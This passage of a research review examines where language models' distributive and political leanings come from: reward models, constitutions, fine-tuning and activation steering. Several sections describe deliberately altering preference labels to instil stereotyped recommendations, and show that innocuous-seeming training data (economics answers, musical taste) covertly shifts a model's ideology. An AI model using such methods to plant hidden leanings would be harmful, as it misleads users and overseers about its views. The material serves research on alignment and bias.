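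The researchers also varied the amount of data, from 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons. It took about 100,000 to shrink the difference substantially, and a reward model built from Qwen still differed from the Llama-based one at 106,000. Another team's Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons. That team's method deliberately preserved part of the original language model, which may have preserved its values as well.

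These experiments support the idea that a reward model inherits preferences, but they don't trace those preferences to pretraining, because the Llama and Gemma models that Christian and colleagues started from had already been through their developers' post-training. Better evidence for pretraining is that the untuned versions of both models showed the same pattern in the probabilities they assigned to agency and communion words. The researchers did not repeat the controlled training for fairness words, so nobody knows how long a difference in preferences for those words would last. Inherited views about how to divide things might be especially durable because few training comparisons involve them.

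If a developer builds both the chat model and the reward model from the same language model, that model's leaning affects π_base in the formula and can also affect r. Suppose the reward model inherits a small extra preference for equal splits, worth 0.2 points. With β = 5, that multiplies the odds of an equal split by about 2.7, on top of whatever leaning the chat model started with. The drift penalty wouldn't correct this, because it only limits movement away from the starting model.

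Christian and colleagues also used the formula in reverse, to calculate the reward that would have turned one model into another, given how likely each model is to give each answer. If a model moved from 50% equal splits to 88%, the odds of an equal split rose from 1 to about 7.3. The logarithm of 7.3 is about 2, and dividing by β = 5 recovers a reward gap of 0.4.

To calculate an implied reward, the researchers treated Llama models as if they were tuned versions of Gemma models, weighting each word by its probability so that very rare words would not dominate. For the "greatest thing ever" prompt, the implied reward was higher for "Freedom" than for "Love" in all 21 pairs of models they compared. DPO has no separate reward model to test, but the same calculation, applied to a model before and after DPO, could give the implied reward for different ways of dividing a bonus.

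Ratings matter as well as inherited leanings. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) altered a growing share of preference labels to favour job recommendations that matched gender stereotypes. As the share rose, chat models trained with ordinary reward models built on those labels made more stereotyped recommendations for both jobs and films, although the altered labels concerned only jobs. If raters consistently prefer equal bonuses, a chat model might similarly come to favour equal splits of rent or inheritances.

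### Whose opinions score highest

If reward models passed on the views of young, educated, left-leaning annotators, their scores should match the opinions of similar people. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared seven public reward models, most of them tested in 2024, with the answers that 60 groups of Americans gave to 493 poll questions. For each question, Elle had the reward model score every permitted answer and converted the scores r into probabilities:

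P(answer) = exp(r(answer)) / sum of exp(r) over all the answers

Elle then measured the Wasserstein distance between these probabilities and each group's answers. The closest match was to people from the American South with less formal education. People with family incomes below $30,000 also ranked well, while people with more extreme political views ranked poorly. The ranking was similar across all seven reward models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 overall and 0.91 among income groups. Results on the PRISM data were broadly similar.

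This is nearly the opposite of what the annotator explanation predicts. It also contrasts with two other findings. Törnberg and Schimmel found that chat models were usually closer to Democrats than to Republicans, and Santurkar and colleagues found a shift towards educated and wealthy people after tuning.

The measure may favour groups whose members disagree with one another. Suppose a question has four ordered answers and a reward model scores them all the same, giving each a probability of 25%. If one group's answers split 30%, 25%, 25% and 20%, the match is 0.95 out of 1. If another group's split 70%, 20%, 5% and 5%, the match is only 0.65. The reward model favours no answer, yet it appears to represent the first group much better. Reward models with closely spaced scores would have a similar effect, which could explain why people with extreme views matched poorly and why the order of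 groups was so similar across models.

Even a genuine match with low-income Americans would be hard to connect to redistribution, because the ranking combines questions about science, personal relationships and politics. A reward model could agree with poorer people about religion and with richer people about taxes.

Elle also added a description of a person to the prompt, such as their income or political party, to test whether this moved the reward models' scores towards the opinions of that person's group. The effects were very small, and the scores often matched the group's opinions better without the description. Chat models, by contrast, shifted a long way when Törnberg and Schimmel introduced the questioner as a conservative Republican. If chat models learned this from a reward model that favours agreement with the user, that reward model should also respond to descriptions like Elle's.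 The seven reward models Elle tested mostly did not, though they are older than the chat models in the comparison.

### Benchmark scores and social bias

Developers usually choose a reward model by its score on a benchmark such as RewardBench, which tests how often the model scores the better answer higher in areas such as chat, reasoning and safety. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, checked whether a high benchmark score also means less social bias. They tested 27 models, 24 of which had published RewardBench scores, on stereotypes, safety and moral judgement. Some of the models were tuned chat models, which they scored through the implicit reward described above.

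Reward models with higher benchmark scores were better at recognising safe and morally acceptable answers, with a rank correlation of 0.80. They were also more likely to avoid racial stereotypes (0.56) and religious ones (0.52). For gender stereotypes, the correlation was −0.37, which could be due to chance. The results for race and religion came mainly from differences between families of base models. Within a family, benchmark scores were almost unrelated to either kind of bias. This fits Christian and colleagues' finding that the choice of base model affects a reward model's values, although families also differ in when developers built them and which preference data they used.

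Averages hid some of the bias. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward model, a leading model, chose between stereotypical sentences and ones that went against the stereotype. It preferred the sentence that went against the stereotype 60% of the time for religion and 57% for race, but only 42% for occupations and 36% for gender. Its overall figure was 49%, which looks neutral. A reward model could likewise favour equal shares when dividing money and the highest total benefit in medicine, yet appear to have no distributive leaning on average.

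The tests closest to distributive fairness came from ETHICS, a collection of moral judgements. Its justice items pair a reasonable statement with an unreasonable one about the same scenario, and the five models that Ghazaryan and Dönmez studied in depth preferred the reasonable one 84 to 91% of the time. A model can do this by recognising a bad argument, without choosing between a larger total and a more equal split.

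The utilitarianism items test which of two situations is more pleasant. They don't require adding up benefits across people, so they don't measure a preference for efficiency. The five models scored between 42% and 56%, close to guessing, with an original prompt that didn't ask for a pleasant situation. When the researchers changed the prompt to ask for one, scores on the standard items rose to between 69% and 79%. A reward model scores an answer to a particular prompt, so low accuracy with an unsuitable prompt doesn't show that its scores are insensitive to welfare.

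### Scoring divisions directly

Han and colleagues have come closest to testing distributive preferences this way, by asking models to judge finished allocations. They used chat models, whose judgements depended heavily on the role in the prompt. By default, Phi-4 accepted every bundle that gave it at least a proportional share, but only 3% of them when the prompt described it as selfish.

A researcher could test reward models with the three divisions from the start of the report: X = (10, 10, 10), Y = (24, 14, 9) and Z = (20, 12, 11). They would write one prompt asking for a fair way to share a bonus, and three answers that differ only in the numbers. Each rule predicts a different order of scores.

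| Rule | Highest score | Middle score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | X | Z | Y |
| Maximin | Z | X | Y |
| Efficiency | Y | Z | X |

A reward model's full ranking is more informative than a chat model's single choice. If Z ranks first, for example, the order of X and Y helps to distinguish concern for the worst-off from a compromise that gives more weight to the total. But a reward model might score X highly just because three equal amounts look tidy, so the researcher would need many sets of amounts, as in the experiments on people, varying both their order and who receives the largest share.

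Hosseini and Khanna's problems would provide harder cases, along with human answers for comparison. GPT-4o often failed to find the equal allocation in them, but a reward model would only have to score allocations that the researcher had already worked out. Some prompts should also ask for a split by hours worked. If equal splits still scored higher, the preference would be strong enough to override an explicit request. The researcher should report results for money, medicine and household costs separately, so that opposite leanings don't cancel out.

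To find out where any preference came from, researchers could next train four reward models, pairing each of two starting models with each of two sets of ratings, one from people who favour equal splits and one from people who favour the highest total. The method in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) could make the ratings more informative. It learns a few shared reward functions and then fits each rater's own weights on them, instead of averaging all the raters into a single score. Freedman tried it with simulated raters who had separate weights for equality and proportionality, a distinction that the fairness category in Christian and colleagues' dictionary doesn't make. Those weights were invented, so the experiment would need real raters.

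Reward models built from different starting models but trained on the same ratings should rank the divisions alike if the preference comes from the ratings. If it comes from the starting models, the rankings should differ, but less so as the reward models are trained on more comparisons. Training a chat model with each reward model would then show whether the preference carries over to the divisions that users see.

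## Written principles used in training

A model applying a constitution can replace human raters in producing the comparisons that train a reward model. If the constitution favoured equal shares, the judging model could apply that preference in thousands of comparisons, even if no annotator held it. But Anthropic's published texts contain much more about treating people equally than about giving them equal amounts. In the closest thing to a controlled test, researchers replaced Anthropic's principles with principles from the public. The resulting model showed less bias between social groups, but its opinions did not measurably shift left or right. The researchers did not test how either model would divide resources.

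### How one clause reaches a model

In Bai and colleagues' method, a model criticises and rewrites its answers using written principles, and a model later uses such principles to choose between pairs of answers. Suppose a manager asks how to share a bonus, and the first answer gives most of it to the manager's friends. A model applying a principle of fairness and impartiality should criticise the favouritism, but it could rewrite the answer to divide the bonus equally or by hours worked. Both divisions are impartial, so the judging model could not choose between them using that principle alone.

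A single principle also has little influence, because each comparison uses only one from the list. Suppose there are 75 equally likely principles. Under a few of them, the judging model always prefers an equal split, and under the rest it picks each answer half the time. If only one principle favours the equal split, the model prefers that split in (1 + 74 × 0.5)/75 of comparisons, or 50.7%. The table uses the earlier formulas for reward scores and the theoretical optimum, with a drift penalty of 0.1 and a model that starts with equal splits half the time.

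| Clauses favouring an equal split | Judgements for the equal split | Equal splits after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 75 | 50.7% | 57% |
| 5 of 75 | 53.3% | 79% |
| 15 of 75 | 60% | 98% |

Repeating an idea in the principles gives it more weight. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Collective Constitutional AI* that the word "harmless" appears six times in the principles Anthropic published in 2023.

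A clause also affects training only if some prompts are relevant to it. Bai and colleagues used their principles only for harmlessness, so a clause about equal shares would rarely have applied. Anthropic now uses its constitution more widely, which gives such a clause more chances to apply. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026), Claude produces the conversations, answers and rankings described earlier, as well as material that helps later models learn the constitution.

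### Equality in Anthropic's 2023 principles

Huang and colleagues reprint the 58 principles that Anthropic used for early Claude models. Several follow the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Under one, the judging model chooses the answer that most supports "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". Another refers to "universal equality, recognition, fair treatment, and protection against discrimination".

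These phrases call for equal treatment, which can still leave people with very different amounts, as in the lottery described earlier.

Only one of the 58 principles lists material goods that everyone should have. It favours respect for the rights to work, to rest and to "have an adequate standard of living, an education, healthcare", among other things. This sets a minimum but leaves open how to divide anything above it. In the earlier example with divisions X = (10, 10, 10), Y = (24, 14, 9) and Z = (20, 12, 11), only X and Z are acceptable if 10 is enough to live on. If 9 is enough, all three are acceptable.

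Another principle based on the same declaration calls for respect for "property rights". A judging model comparing answers about a wealth tax to pay for hospitals might choose the answer supporting the tax under the first principle and the one opposing it under the second.

Some of the other principles concern the model's own conduct, including one that favours answers showing "a preference for being obedient and less selfish". This might make a model more generous in a dictator game, where its own payoff is at stake. It wouldn't explain an even split, since the least selfish offer is the whole amount. It also gives no guidance on how to divide money among other people.

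### What the 2026 constitution leaves to judgement

The document that replaced this list in January 2026 relies much less on separate instructions. Anthropic generally favours "cultivating good values and judgment over strict rules and decision procedures", because rules often don't cover every situation.

When a request might cause harm, Claude should weigh several values, which Anthropic lists "in no particular order". They include "equal and fair treatment of all individuals", "protection of vulnerable groups", people's autonomy, the rule of law, and society's benefits from innovation and progress. When medicine is scarce, protecting the vulnerable might favour the sickest patient, while concern for social benefit might favour the division that saves the most lives. Equal treatment rules out favouritism but is compatible with either. Two judging models could therefore follow the same text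 and choose different divisions.

Much of the constitution's text on vulnerability is about users whom an answer might harm, such as people at risk of suicide, rather than people with little money. Its guidance on harm also covers how severe a harm is, whether it can be reversed and how many people it affects, which is closer to adding up harms and benefits than to equalising shares.

The passages on shared benefits are similarly broad. Anthropic counts AI that serves "some narrow class of people rather than humanity as a whole" among the biggest risk factors for a global catastrophe. It also hopes AI-driven growth could lift billions of people out of poverty. Someone could agree with both and still think a salesperson who brings in more business deserves a larger bonus.

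The constitution does not define a fair division. When Anthropic uses an ethical term without explaining it, the term should mean "whatever it normally does when used in that context". A model learns ordinary usage largely from its pretraining text, so a judging model asked which of two divisions is fairer would probably rely on associations from pretraining. A leaning that appeared to come from the constitution might therefore have started in pretraining.

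Other instructions matter more for particular allocation tasks. In a negotiation, Claude should be considerate towards the other side "but without representing their interests". An adviser following this in an ultimatum game would try to get the client a good deal rather than an equal one. Claude should also respect users' decisions about matters within their purview, so if a manager wants a bonus divided according to hours worked, Claude should normally divide it that way.

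The public text may be incomplete, because Anthropic also writes narrower guidelines and may use some of them in training without publishing them widely. These guidelines must be consistent with the constitution, but the constitution is compatible with several ways of dividing a bonus.

### Replacing the developer's principles with the public's

Huang and colleagues had 1,002 American adults help write rules for a chatbot. The sample was representative in age, gender, income and geography, but everyone had already read about or discussed generative AI. Participants cast 38,252 votes on proposed rules and could add their own. After the team removed duplicates and unusable entries, 275 proposed rules remained.

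The team sorted participants into two groups by how they voted. It scored each statement by multiplying the estimated shares of the two groups that agreed with it, and kept statements scoring at least about 0.723. A statement with equal support in both groups needed slightly more than 85% in each, since 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225. A statement with 95% support in the larger group and 70% in the smaller would score 0.665 and fail, even though about 86% of all participants agreed with it.

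This rule stops a majority from imposing its views, but it also removes the most contested statements about distribution. The rejected statements include two of the researchers' starting examples, one putting the common good above individual preferences and the other putting personal responsibility and liberty above collective welfare. A third starting example, about prioritising the needs of marginalised communities, is also missing from the final list.

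The final list has 75 principles. They favour answers that are "most fair and impartial", encourage "the common good between humans" and support "treating everyone equally well". One calls for accepting people from different economic backgrounds. None mentions living standards, healthcare or property, so the public's list has even less about material goods than Anthropic's.

In *Public Constitutional AI* (2024), the legal scholar Abiri argues that a private company's principles lack democratic legitimacy and that the public should help draft the text used to train all frontier models in a jurisdiction. If the drafters required similarly broad agreement, they might leave the hardest questions about distribution to the judging model as well.

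Huang and colleagues then trained one model on each list. Both models had the same pretraining data, prompts, settings, random seeds and human ratings of helpfulness.

| Test | Public principles | Anthropic's principles |
|---|---|---|
| Broad knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Bias between social groups (BBQ) | Lower in all nine categories | Higher in all nine categories |
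| Match with Americans' opinions | 2 to 3 points lower for every political group | 2 to 3 points higher for every political group |

The bias test uses questions that don't include enough information to answer them and checks whether the model falls back on stereotypes. The improvement was comparatively large for disability, which fits the public's principle about accessibility for disabled people, a principle with no close equivalent in Anthropic's list.

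To measure political opinions, the researchers used the poll questions from Santurkar and colleagues' study. The public-principles model matched every political group less well, from very conservative to very liberal, but it did not measurably shift toward any group relative to the others. The researchers believe this model declined to give an opinion more often, which would make it less like any group.

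Some clauses clearly affected behaviour. The public's list includes a clause calling for the "least scary" answer, and the model trained on it refused to write a very scary story about death, while the other model wrote one. Two of the researchers had designed prompts to bring out such differences, so the example doesn't show how often a clause matters. The example closest to a distributive question was a complaint about someone with twenty items in a quick checkout line. Both models declined to judge the shopper, and neither discussed whether the shopper was being fair to the people waiting.

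The experiment is better evidence about the effect of a whole list than about the effect of any one clause, because the two lists shared only about half of their concepts and differed in many ways at once. The team also trained only one model per list, so the results don't show how much two models trained on the same list would differ by chance. Neither list took sides on taxes or welfare, so the lack of a political shift is not surprising, and it doesn't show that a clause calling for equal shares would have no effect.

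### Rules about political neutrality

Written principles can also work against a leaning. Anthropic's 2023 list favoured answers that avoid implying the model has opinions, and the public's list favoured "balanced and objective information that reflects all sides". In its 2026 constitution, Anthropic wants people "across the political spectrum" to see Claude as fair. It asks Claude, by default, to show "professional reticence" about its own opinions on hot-button issues and to use neutral terms where possible. A business that builds a product on Claude can change some of these defaults, for example to produce one-sided material for debate practice.

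Neutrality rules should affect policy questions more than allocation tasks, because a model asked to divide a bonus has to choose some division. Neutrality training could therefore move a model's audit score closer to the centre without changing its habit of splitting money equally.

A judging model also has to decide which questions are contested. Anthropic gives abortion as an example of a hot-button issue and calls for multiple perspectives where there is no "empirical or moral consensus". If a judging model has the tilt towards government intervention that Lee and colleagues found, it might treat a disputed economic claim as settled and accept a one-sided answer.

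Principles with similar aims can still lead to different answers. When Huang and colleagues asked whether climate change is real, both the model trained on Anthropic's 2023 principles and the public-principles model declined to judge. But the public-principles model added that the scientific consensus overwhelmingly supports human-caused climate change. A rule that favours objectivity could similarly lead a model to report evidence about the effects of redistribution that a more reticent model would leave out.

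### Does the text cause the leaning or describe it?

Anthropic describes the constitution as a document that "expresses and shapes who Claude is". If it mainly expresses values that Claude already had, a match between the text and Claude's behaviour is weak evidence that the text caused that behaviour. Several Claude models contributed to the document, so parts of it may reflect values produced by earlier training.

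Comparing successive Claude models doesn't distinguish between the two possibilities, because the models differ in many other fine-tuning decisions as well as in their character training. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026) analyses 300,000 real conversations and places the values that Claude expresses on four scales, one of which runs from emotional warmth to rigour. The company hopes the method will eventually help it connect differences in values to differences in training.

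The text could also cause a distributive leaning without mentioning distribution. Anthropic believes that training Claude on even narrow behaviour often has broad effects on how the model understands itself. Its example is a hypothetical rule to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, which might teach Claude to care more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to. By the same reasoning, training a model to look after vulnerable users might lead it to favour the worst-off person when it divides money. This mechanism is plausible, but the example is not experimental evidence for it.

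Anthropic's principles can't be the only source of egalitarian choices. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both usually picked the perfectly equal allocation from Hosseini and Khanna's menus, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o with its own methods. Shared pretraining text, or a common understanding of the word "fairest", would explain the similarity more easily than one company's constitution.

### A test of one distributive clause

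To test this directly, a researcher could train several copies of one model on constitutions that differ by a single clause, then ask each copy to share money using many sets of options like X, Y and Z.

| Added clause favours the answer that... | Expected choice if the clause works |
|---|---|
| Makes shares most equal | X |
| Produces the largest total | Y |
| Gives the most to the worst-off person | Z |
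| Is fairest | Depends on the judging model |
| Is most creative | No change |

The last clause controls for the effect of simply adding another principle. The "fairest" clause tests whether a vague term adds anything to the judging model's existing preferences.

The researcher could do part of this test without training a chat model. The judging model would compare the three divisions under each clause, with the order of the answers reversed half the time. If it preferred X even when the clause called for the largest total, training on its choices could not teach the chat model to follow that clause. Repeating the comparisons with another developer's judging model would show how much the interpretation of "fairest" depends on the judge.

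A clause with worked examples would also be worth testing. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares models that interpret principles to judges, who use earlier cases to decide what a general rule requires. A few examples of bonuses divided among people who worked different hours might reduce disagreement between judging models more than a longer definition of fairness would.

The full experiment would need training prompts about dividing things, rather than the harmful prompts Huang and colleagues used. Each clause should come up equally often, and the researcher should train several copies with different random seeds. The researcher should also count refusals separately, because otherwise a copy that refuses to choose could look less egalitarian than one that follows a different rule.

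The researcher could train the model only on prompts about bonuses, then test it on rent, scarce medicine and tax policy. If the equal-shares clause changed only the answers about bonuses, the model would have learned a narrow rule. If the clause also increased the model's support for taxes on the rich, that would be evidence that the same training can produce both egalitarian allocations and left-leaning economic answers.

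## Experiments that change a model's leaning

Several teams have changed how a model answers economic questions or shares money, either by training it further or by altering its internal activity. A few hundred training examples can shift a model's opinions on subjects the examples never mention, and changing a small set of internal features can lower the share of money it gives away from nearly half towards zero. These experiments show ways a distributive leaning could arise, but they are much weaker evidence of how existing models acquired theirs.

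### Two hundred economics answers

Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, had Claude Opus 4 answer 200 technical economics questions from a left-wing, a right-wing and a balanced position. On the best tax base, for example, the left-wing answer recommends taxing capital and wealth, the right-wing answer favors taxing consumption, and the balanced one weighs efficiency against equity. The researchers told Claude not to mention parties or politicians or use moralistic language about fairness. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on each set of answers.

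They tested the copies on ten subjects outside economics, including criminal justice, medicine and cultural taste. GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 0 (right-wing) to 1 (left-wing). The other tests in the table didn't need a model to score the answers.

| Test | Before | After right-wing answers | After balanced answers | After left-wing answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in lean on ten other subjects | – | −0.20 | −0.05 | +0.20 |
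| Left-wing option chosen from a pair | 70% | 42% | 59% | 86% |
| Match with Democrats minus match with Republicans, Pew questions | +0.05 | +0.01 | +0.03 | +0.07 |
| Political Compass economic score (−10 is furthest left) | −8.4 | −4.0 | −3.5 | −10.0 |

The left-wing and right-wing copies moved in the expected direction on all ten subjects, and three other judging models gave very similar results. Scores on school mathematics stayed within 1 percentage point of the original model's, so the training hadn't simply damaged the model.

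On the Political Compass Test, however, the balanced answers moved the economic score slightly further right than the right-wing answers did. Part of that shift may therefore come from weakening GPT-4.1's original left-wing leaning, which any set of answers less left-wing than its own could do.

Training on musical taste changed economic opinions even more. Graham and colleagues wrote 100 short conversations about music, with no policy content and two sets of answers, one preferring country and the other preferring pop, indie and hip-hop. Training on the country answers moved the model's economic score from −8.4 to +3.4. On Pew's questions about economic inequality, the copy trained on the country answers matched Republicans better than Democrats by 0.06, while the copy trained on the other set matched Democrats better by 0.15. These two copies differed more than the left-wing and right-wing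 economics copies did.

The researchers also tried material that a company might use. Answers to 62 practical business questions, on topics such as pricing and investment, produced shifts about three quarters as large as those from the academic answers. About 50 answers in the voice of a human-resources consultant who stresses equity moved the model left 90% as far as the left-wing economics answers did.

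Mixing in neutral data weakened the effect. When Graham and colleagues added 200 generic answers that GPT-4.1 had written itself, the leftward shift halved to 0.10 and the rightward one fell to 0.02. They attribute the difference to GPT-4.1's existing left lean. Real post-training data is much more diluted. Ceron and colleagues' sample of Olmo 3's fine-tuning data had about 37 neutral documents for every left-leaning or right-leaning one, although the full dataset contains thousands of political documents rather than 200.

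The effect was smaller in Google's Gemma 3 12B, at −0.04 for the right-wing answers and +0.09 for the left-wing ones. The balanced answers moved Gemma by −0.06, further right than the right-wing answers did. On this measure, then, only the leftward shift clearly depends on the slant of the training data. When Gemma had to choose between two options, the right-wing answers had an effect of 18 percentage points, compared with 6.5 for the balanced answers.

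None of these tests asked a model to divide anything, so they show only that narrow training can change stated opinions about inequality.

### Inferring who is speaking

Graham and colleagues suggest that the model infers what kind of person would give the training answers, then answers other questions as that person would. In pretraining text, an author who favours wealth taxes is probably more likely than average to favour strict environmental rules, and a model that learns such associations predicts text better. Fine-tuning could teach the model left-wing answers to 200 separate questions, or it could change the kind of author the model imitates, which would also change its answers on other topics.

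Weak clues about the author add up quickly. Suppose each training answer is 5% more likely to come from one kind of author than from another. Five answers multiply the odds in favour of that author by 1.05⁵, or about 1.3, while 200 answers multiply them by 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000. Fine-tuning favours any single change that makes all 200 answers more likely, although it doesn't calculate these odds explicitly.

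The comparison with few-shot prompting, which puts examples in the prompt without changing the model, partly supports this account. Graham and colleagues showed the original GPT-4.1 five of the training answers and told it to keep the same perspective on all topics. On economics, this produced most of the shift that fine-tuning did. On other subjects, five left-wing answers moved the model by about 0.15, roughly three quarters of the fine-tuned shift, but five right-wing answers hardly moved it.

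GPT-4.1 already associated left-wing economics with other left-wing views before the fine-tuning. The researchers conclude that prompting shows the direction of the change and that fine-tuning amplifies it. But the two methods also used different numbers of examples. The prompt contained five, while fine-tuning used 200, each four times. If the model is inferring what kind of person wrote the examples, more examples should strengthen that inference under either method, so a fairer comparison would use the same number in both.

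A copy of the model trained on answers in the voice of a snobbish classical-music professor gave right-wing answers about transgender people and left-wing ones about the environment. This mixture also fits the persona explanation, because it looks more like a particular character's views than a shift along a left-right scale.

But personas can't easily explain all the results. The copies trained on left-wing economics also chose to turn left more often at an imaginary fork in the road, which economic views give no reason to do. Graham and colleagues suspect a shallow association between words, but say the cause of the wider effect "remains unanswered".

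### Could kindness bring equal shares with it?

An egalitarian leaning could arise in a similar way. If patient, considerate writers in the pretraining text also tend to recommend equal shares, then training a model to be patient and considerate could make it split things evenly. This would explain how the leaning could arise even though so few training examples involve dividing anything, which is a problem for the annotator explanation.

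*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for the first step. The researchers recorded tuned models' internal activity while the models answered normally and while they played characters such as a bard or a ghost. The average difference between the two gave a direction from role-playing towards the default assistant. The researchers then shifted the internal activity of the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B in that direction while the models completed openings such as "My job is to". The completions increasingly described supportive professionals, such as therapists and consultants, and traits such as friendliness and kindness.

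The base models therefore already linked something about the assistant to helpful, agreeable people. In two of the three tuned models the researchers studied, "generous" was among the five traits, out of 240, closest to the default assistant. But these patterns come from how the models talk, and the experiments with base models didn't involve giving or sharing.

Kindness also doesn't imply equality. A kind person might give the largest share to whoever needs it most, and a consultant might recommend the division with the highest total. A considerate adviser may put the client first, which would fit how Llama 4 Scout offers nearly half when it is a player but recommends offering almost nothing when it is an adviser.

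*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (Lu, Dhanda and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-4o almost always cooperated in economic games, while the company's small reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, hardly ever did except when accepting offers in the ultimatum game. This suggests that training a model to be a helpful assistant is not enough to make it share. Either the reasoning models had acquired a different persona, or their training in mathematics and code outweighed the assistant persona.

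A direct test could adapt the method of Graham and colleagues. Researchers would write considerate and brusque answers to the same questions, with identical facts and no mention of politics, money or sharing, and fine-tune one copy of a model on each set. They would then ask both copies to divide things among other people, in cases where splitting equally, favoring the neediest and maximizing the total lead to different divisions. If the persona explanation is right, the considerate copy should split things more equally. If it gave more to the neediest person instead, the training would have taught kindness without egalitarianism. The researchers should also repeat the test with the considerate answers mixed into other training data at the proportion found in real post-training, because an effect that appears only in concentrated training may have little to do with ordinary chat models.

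### Training towards a chosen preference

Another way to change a leaning is to write down the desired preference as a formula and train the model on choices that follow it. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues did this with GPT-4o, using

U = (1 − κ) · A + κ · B

Here A is the player's expected payoff given what the other player is likely to do, and B is what the player would get if the other followed the same strategy. The weight κ (kappa) measures how much the player cares about acting in a way everyone could adopt, an idea from Immanuel Kant. The researchers trained one copy with κ = 0, or pure self-interest, and another with κ = 0.5, which they call moral.

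For example, in a game where two players choose at the same time, each gets 65 if both cooperate and 25 if both betray. If only one betrays, the betrayer gets 90 and the other gets 10. For a player who thinks the other has a 30% chance of cooperating, cooperation gives A = 0.3 × 65 + 0.7 × 10 = 26.5 and B = 65, while betrayal gives A = 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 25 = 44.5 and B = 25. Betrayal scores higher when κ = 0 (44.5 versus 26.5), but cooperation scores higher when κ = 0.5 (45.75 versus 34.75).

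Lu, Dhanda and colleagues trained each copy on 400 synthetic examples of a version of the game in which one player moves first. Every example had different payoffs and included the reasoning that led to the best choice. They then tested the copies on this game and two others, and compared the copies with 112 people from an earlier experiment.

| | People | GPT-4o | Self-interested copy | Moral copy |
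|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated when moving first | 30% | 97% | 100% | 98% |
| Cooperated after the other player did | 31% | 98% | 0% | 89% |
| Offered an equal split in the ultimatum game | 51% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Estimated aversion to having more (β) | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.44 |

The training clearly changed what the self-interested copy did after the other player had cooperated. But when it moved first, it still always cooperated, even though its stated beliefs about the other player made betrayal more profitable. The researchers suspect that too many of their training examples rewarded cooperating when moving first.

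The formula behind the training choices also gave no weight to gaps between the players' payoffs, so the ideal β was 0 for both copies. The estimated β fell from 0.61 in GPT-4o but stayed well above 0 in both. These estimates summarise behaviour under an assumed formula, and Lu, Dhanda and colleagues warn against reading them as the model's motives.

A model can keep splitting evenly after training meant to make it selfish, because an even split can be the selfish choice. The self-interested copy predicted that other players would accept an unequal offer at most about half the time. If the proposer tries for 60 and gets only 10 after a refusal, an unequal offer with a 50% chance of acceptance is worth 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 10 = 35 on average, less than the 50 from an even split.

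Prompting GPT-4o to be self-interested or moral worked less well, because it cooperated a lot under both instructions. The fine-tuned preferences also carried over to some new situations. In questions about self-driving cars, both copies endorsed saving the larger number of people, but the self-interested copy's stated willingness to buy such a car fell when its own family would be at risk. The same method could train a model towards equal splits or maximin, but Lu, Dhanda and colleagues didn't try either.

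### Internal features for giving

Fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour without showing which internal processes produce the change. In their study of altruism in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Zhang and colleagues looked for the processes behind the model's gifts in the dictator game, without retraining it. Under a neutral prompt, the model gave away 46.4% of $100 on average. Calling it a "generous" decision maker raised this to only 49.1%, still less than half, while calling it "selfish" lowered it to 22.1%. The model's default was therefore already close to its generous setting.

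For each token, every layer of the model produces a list of 4,096 numbers. The individual numbers are hard to interpret because each mixes many signals. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild the list by adding together a few patterns, called features, from a large dictionary (here, 262,144 per layer). Because only a few features are active at once, each is more likely to correspond to something recognisable, such as the idea of splitting in half.

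The researchers subtracted the model's internal state under the selfish prompt from its state under the generous one and measured how strongly each feature contributed to the difference. They kept features that contributed in the same direction across nine versions of the prompts and selected the strongest 2,048, or 0.024% of the total. Some of these features promoted words such as "split" and "equal", and others promoted "zero" or "minimal".

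They next kept the generous prompt but set the features to the values they had under the selfish prompt, which moved the gifts towards the selfish level. The reverse swap had the opposite effect. A group of 328 features that were relatively more active in multi-step reasoning tasks had the largest effect. Swapping these alone lowered giving under the generous prompt by 10.3 percentage points, compared with 0.6 points for the same number of features chosen at random from those the researchers had left unclassified.

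The swap needs a generous and a selfish version of each prompt. Steering doesn't. It adds a fixed push to the model's internal state as it answers:

h′ = h + αf

Here h is the original state at a layer, f is the generous-minus-selfish difference in the selected features, and α sets the direction and strength of the change. Under the neutral prompt, positive values of α moved the model's gifts towards an equal split and negative values moved them towards zero. Cook and colleagues' control vectors had a similar effect in other models.

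The same push worked in games the researchers hadn't used to find it. Contributions to a shared pool and offers in the ultimatum game rose and fell with α, as did the trust-game investments described earlier.

The positive push raised the smallest offer that players receiving an ultimatum offer would accept. Pure generosity should have lowered it, since a generous person would let the other player keep more. The features therefore seem closer to a norm of fair or equal shares than to kindness, though a general tendency to move amounts towards the middle of the range would produce the same result.

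To check for such a numerical effect, Zhang and colleagues steered the model on three short puzzles with numerical answers, including one about the price of a bat and a ball. The answers barely changed. This rules out the possibility that steering changes every number the model gives, but the answers may have stayed the same because each puzzle has a correct one. A stricter test would ask for an amount that has no correct value and affects nobody else. The researchers also steered the model in choices about saving and risk, but they treated these choices as possibly related to generosity, not as a placebo.

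All the games also involved the model's own payoff, so this work doesn't show whether the features would make the model choose a more equal division among three other people.

### A sufficient cause and the actual one

Each intervention shifted some leaning in a particular model, but that doesn't establish that the same thing produced the leaning in the original training. Training on economics answers, musical tastes and workplace advice each moved GPT-4.1 to the left. Other teams have changed models' views through pretraining text, or passed on a trait by training on numbers unrelated to it. Because so many kinds of data can produce a leaning, showing that one of them does is only weak evidence of where the original leaning came from.

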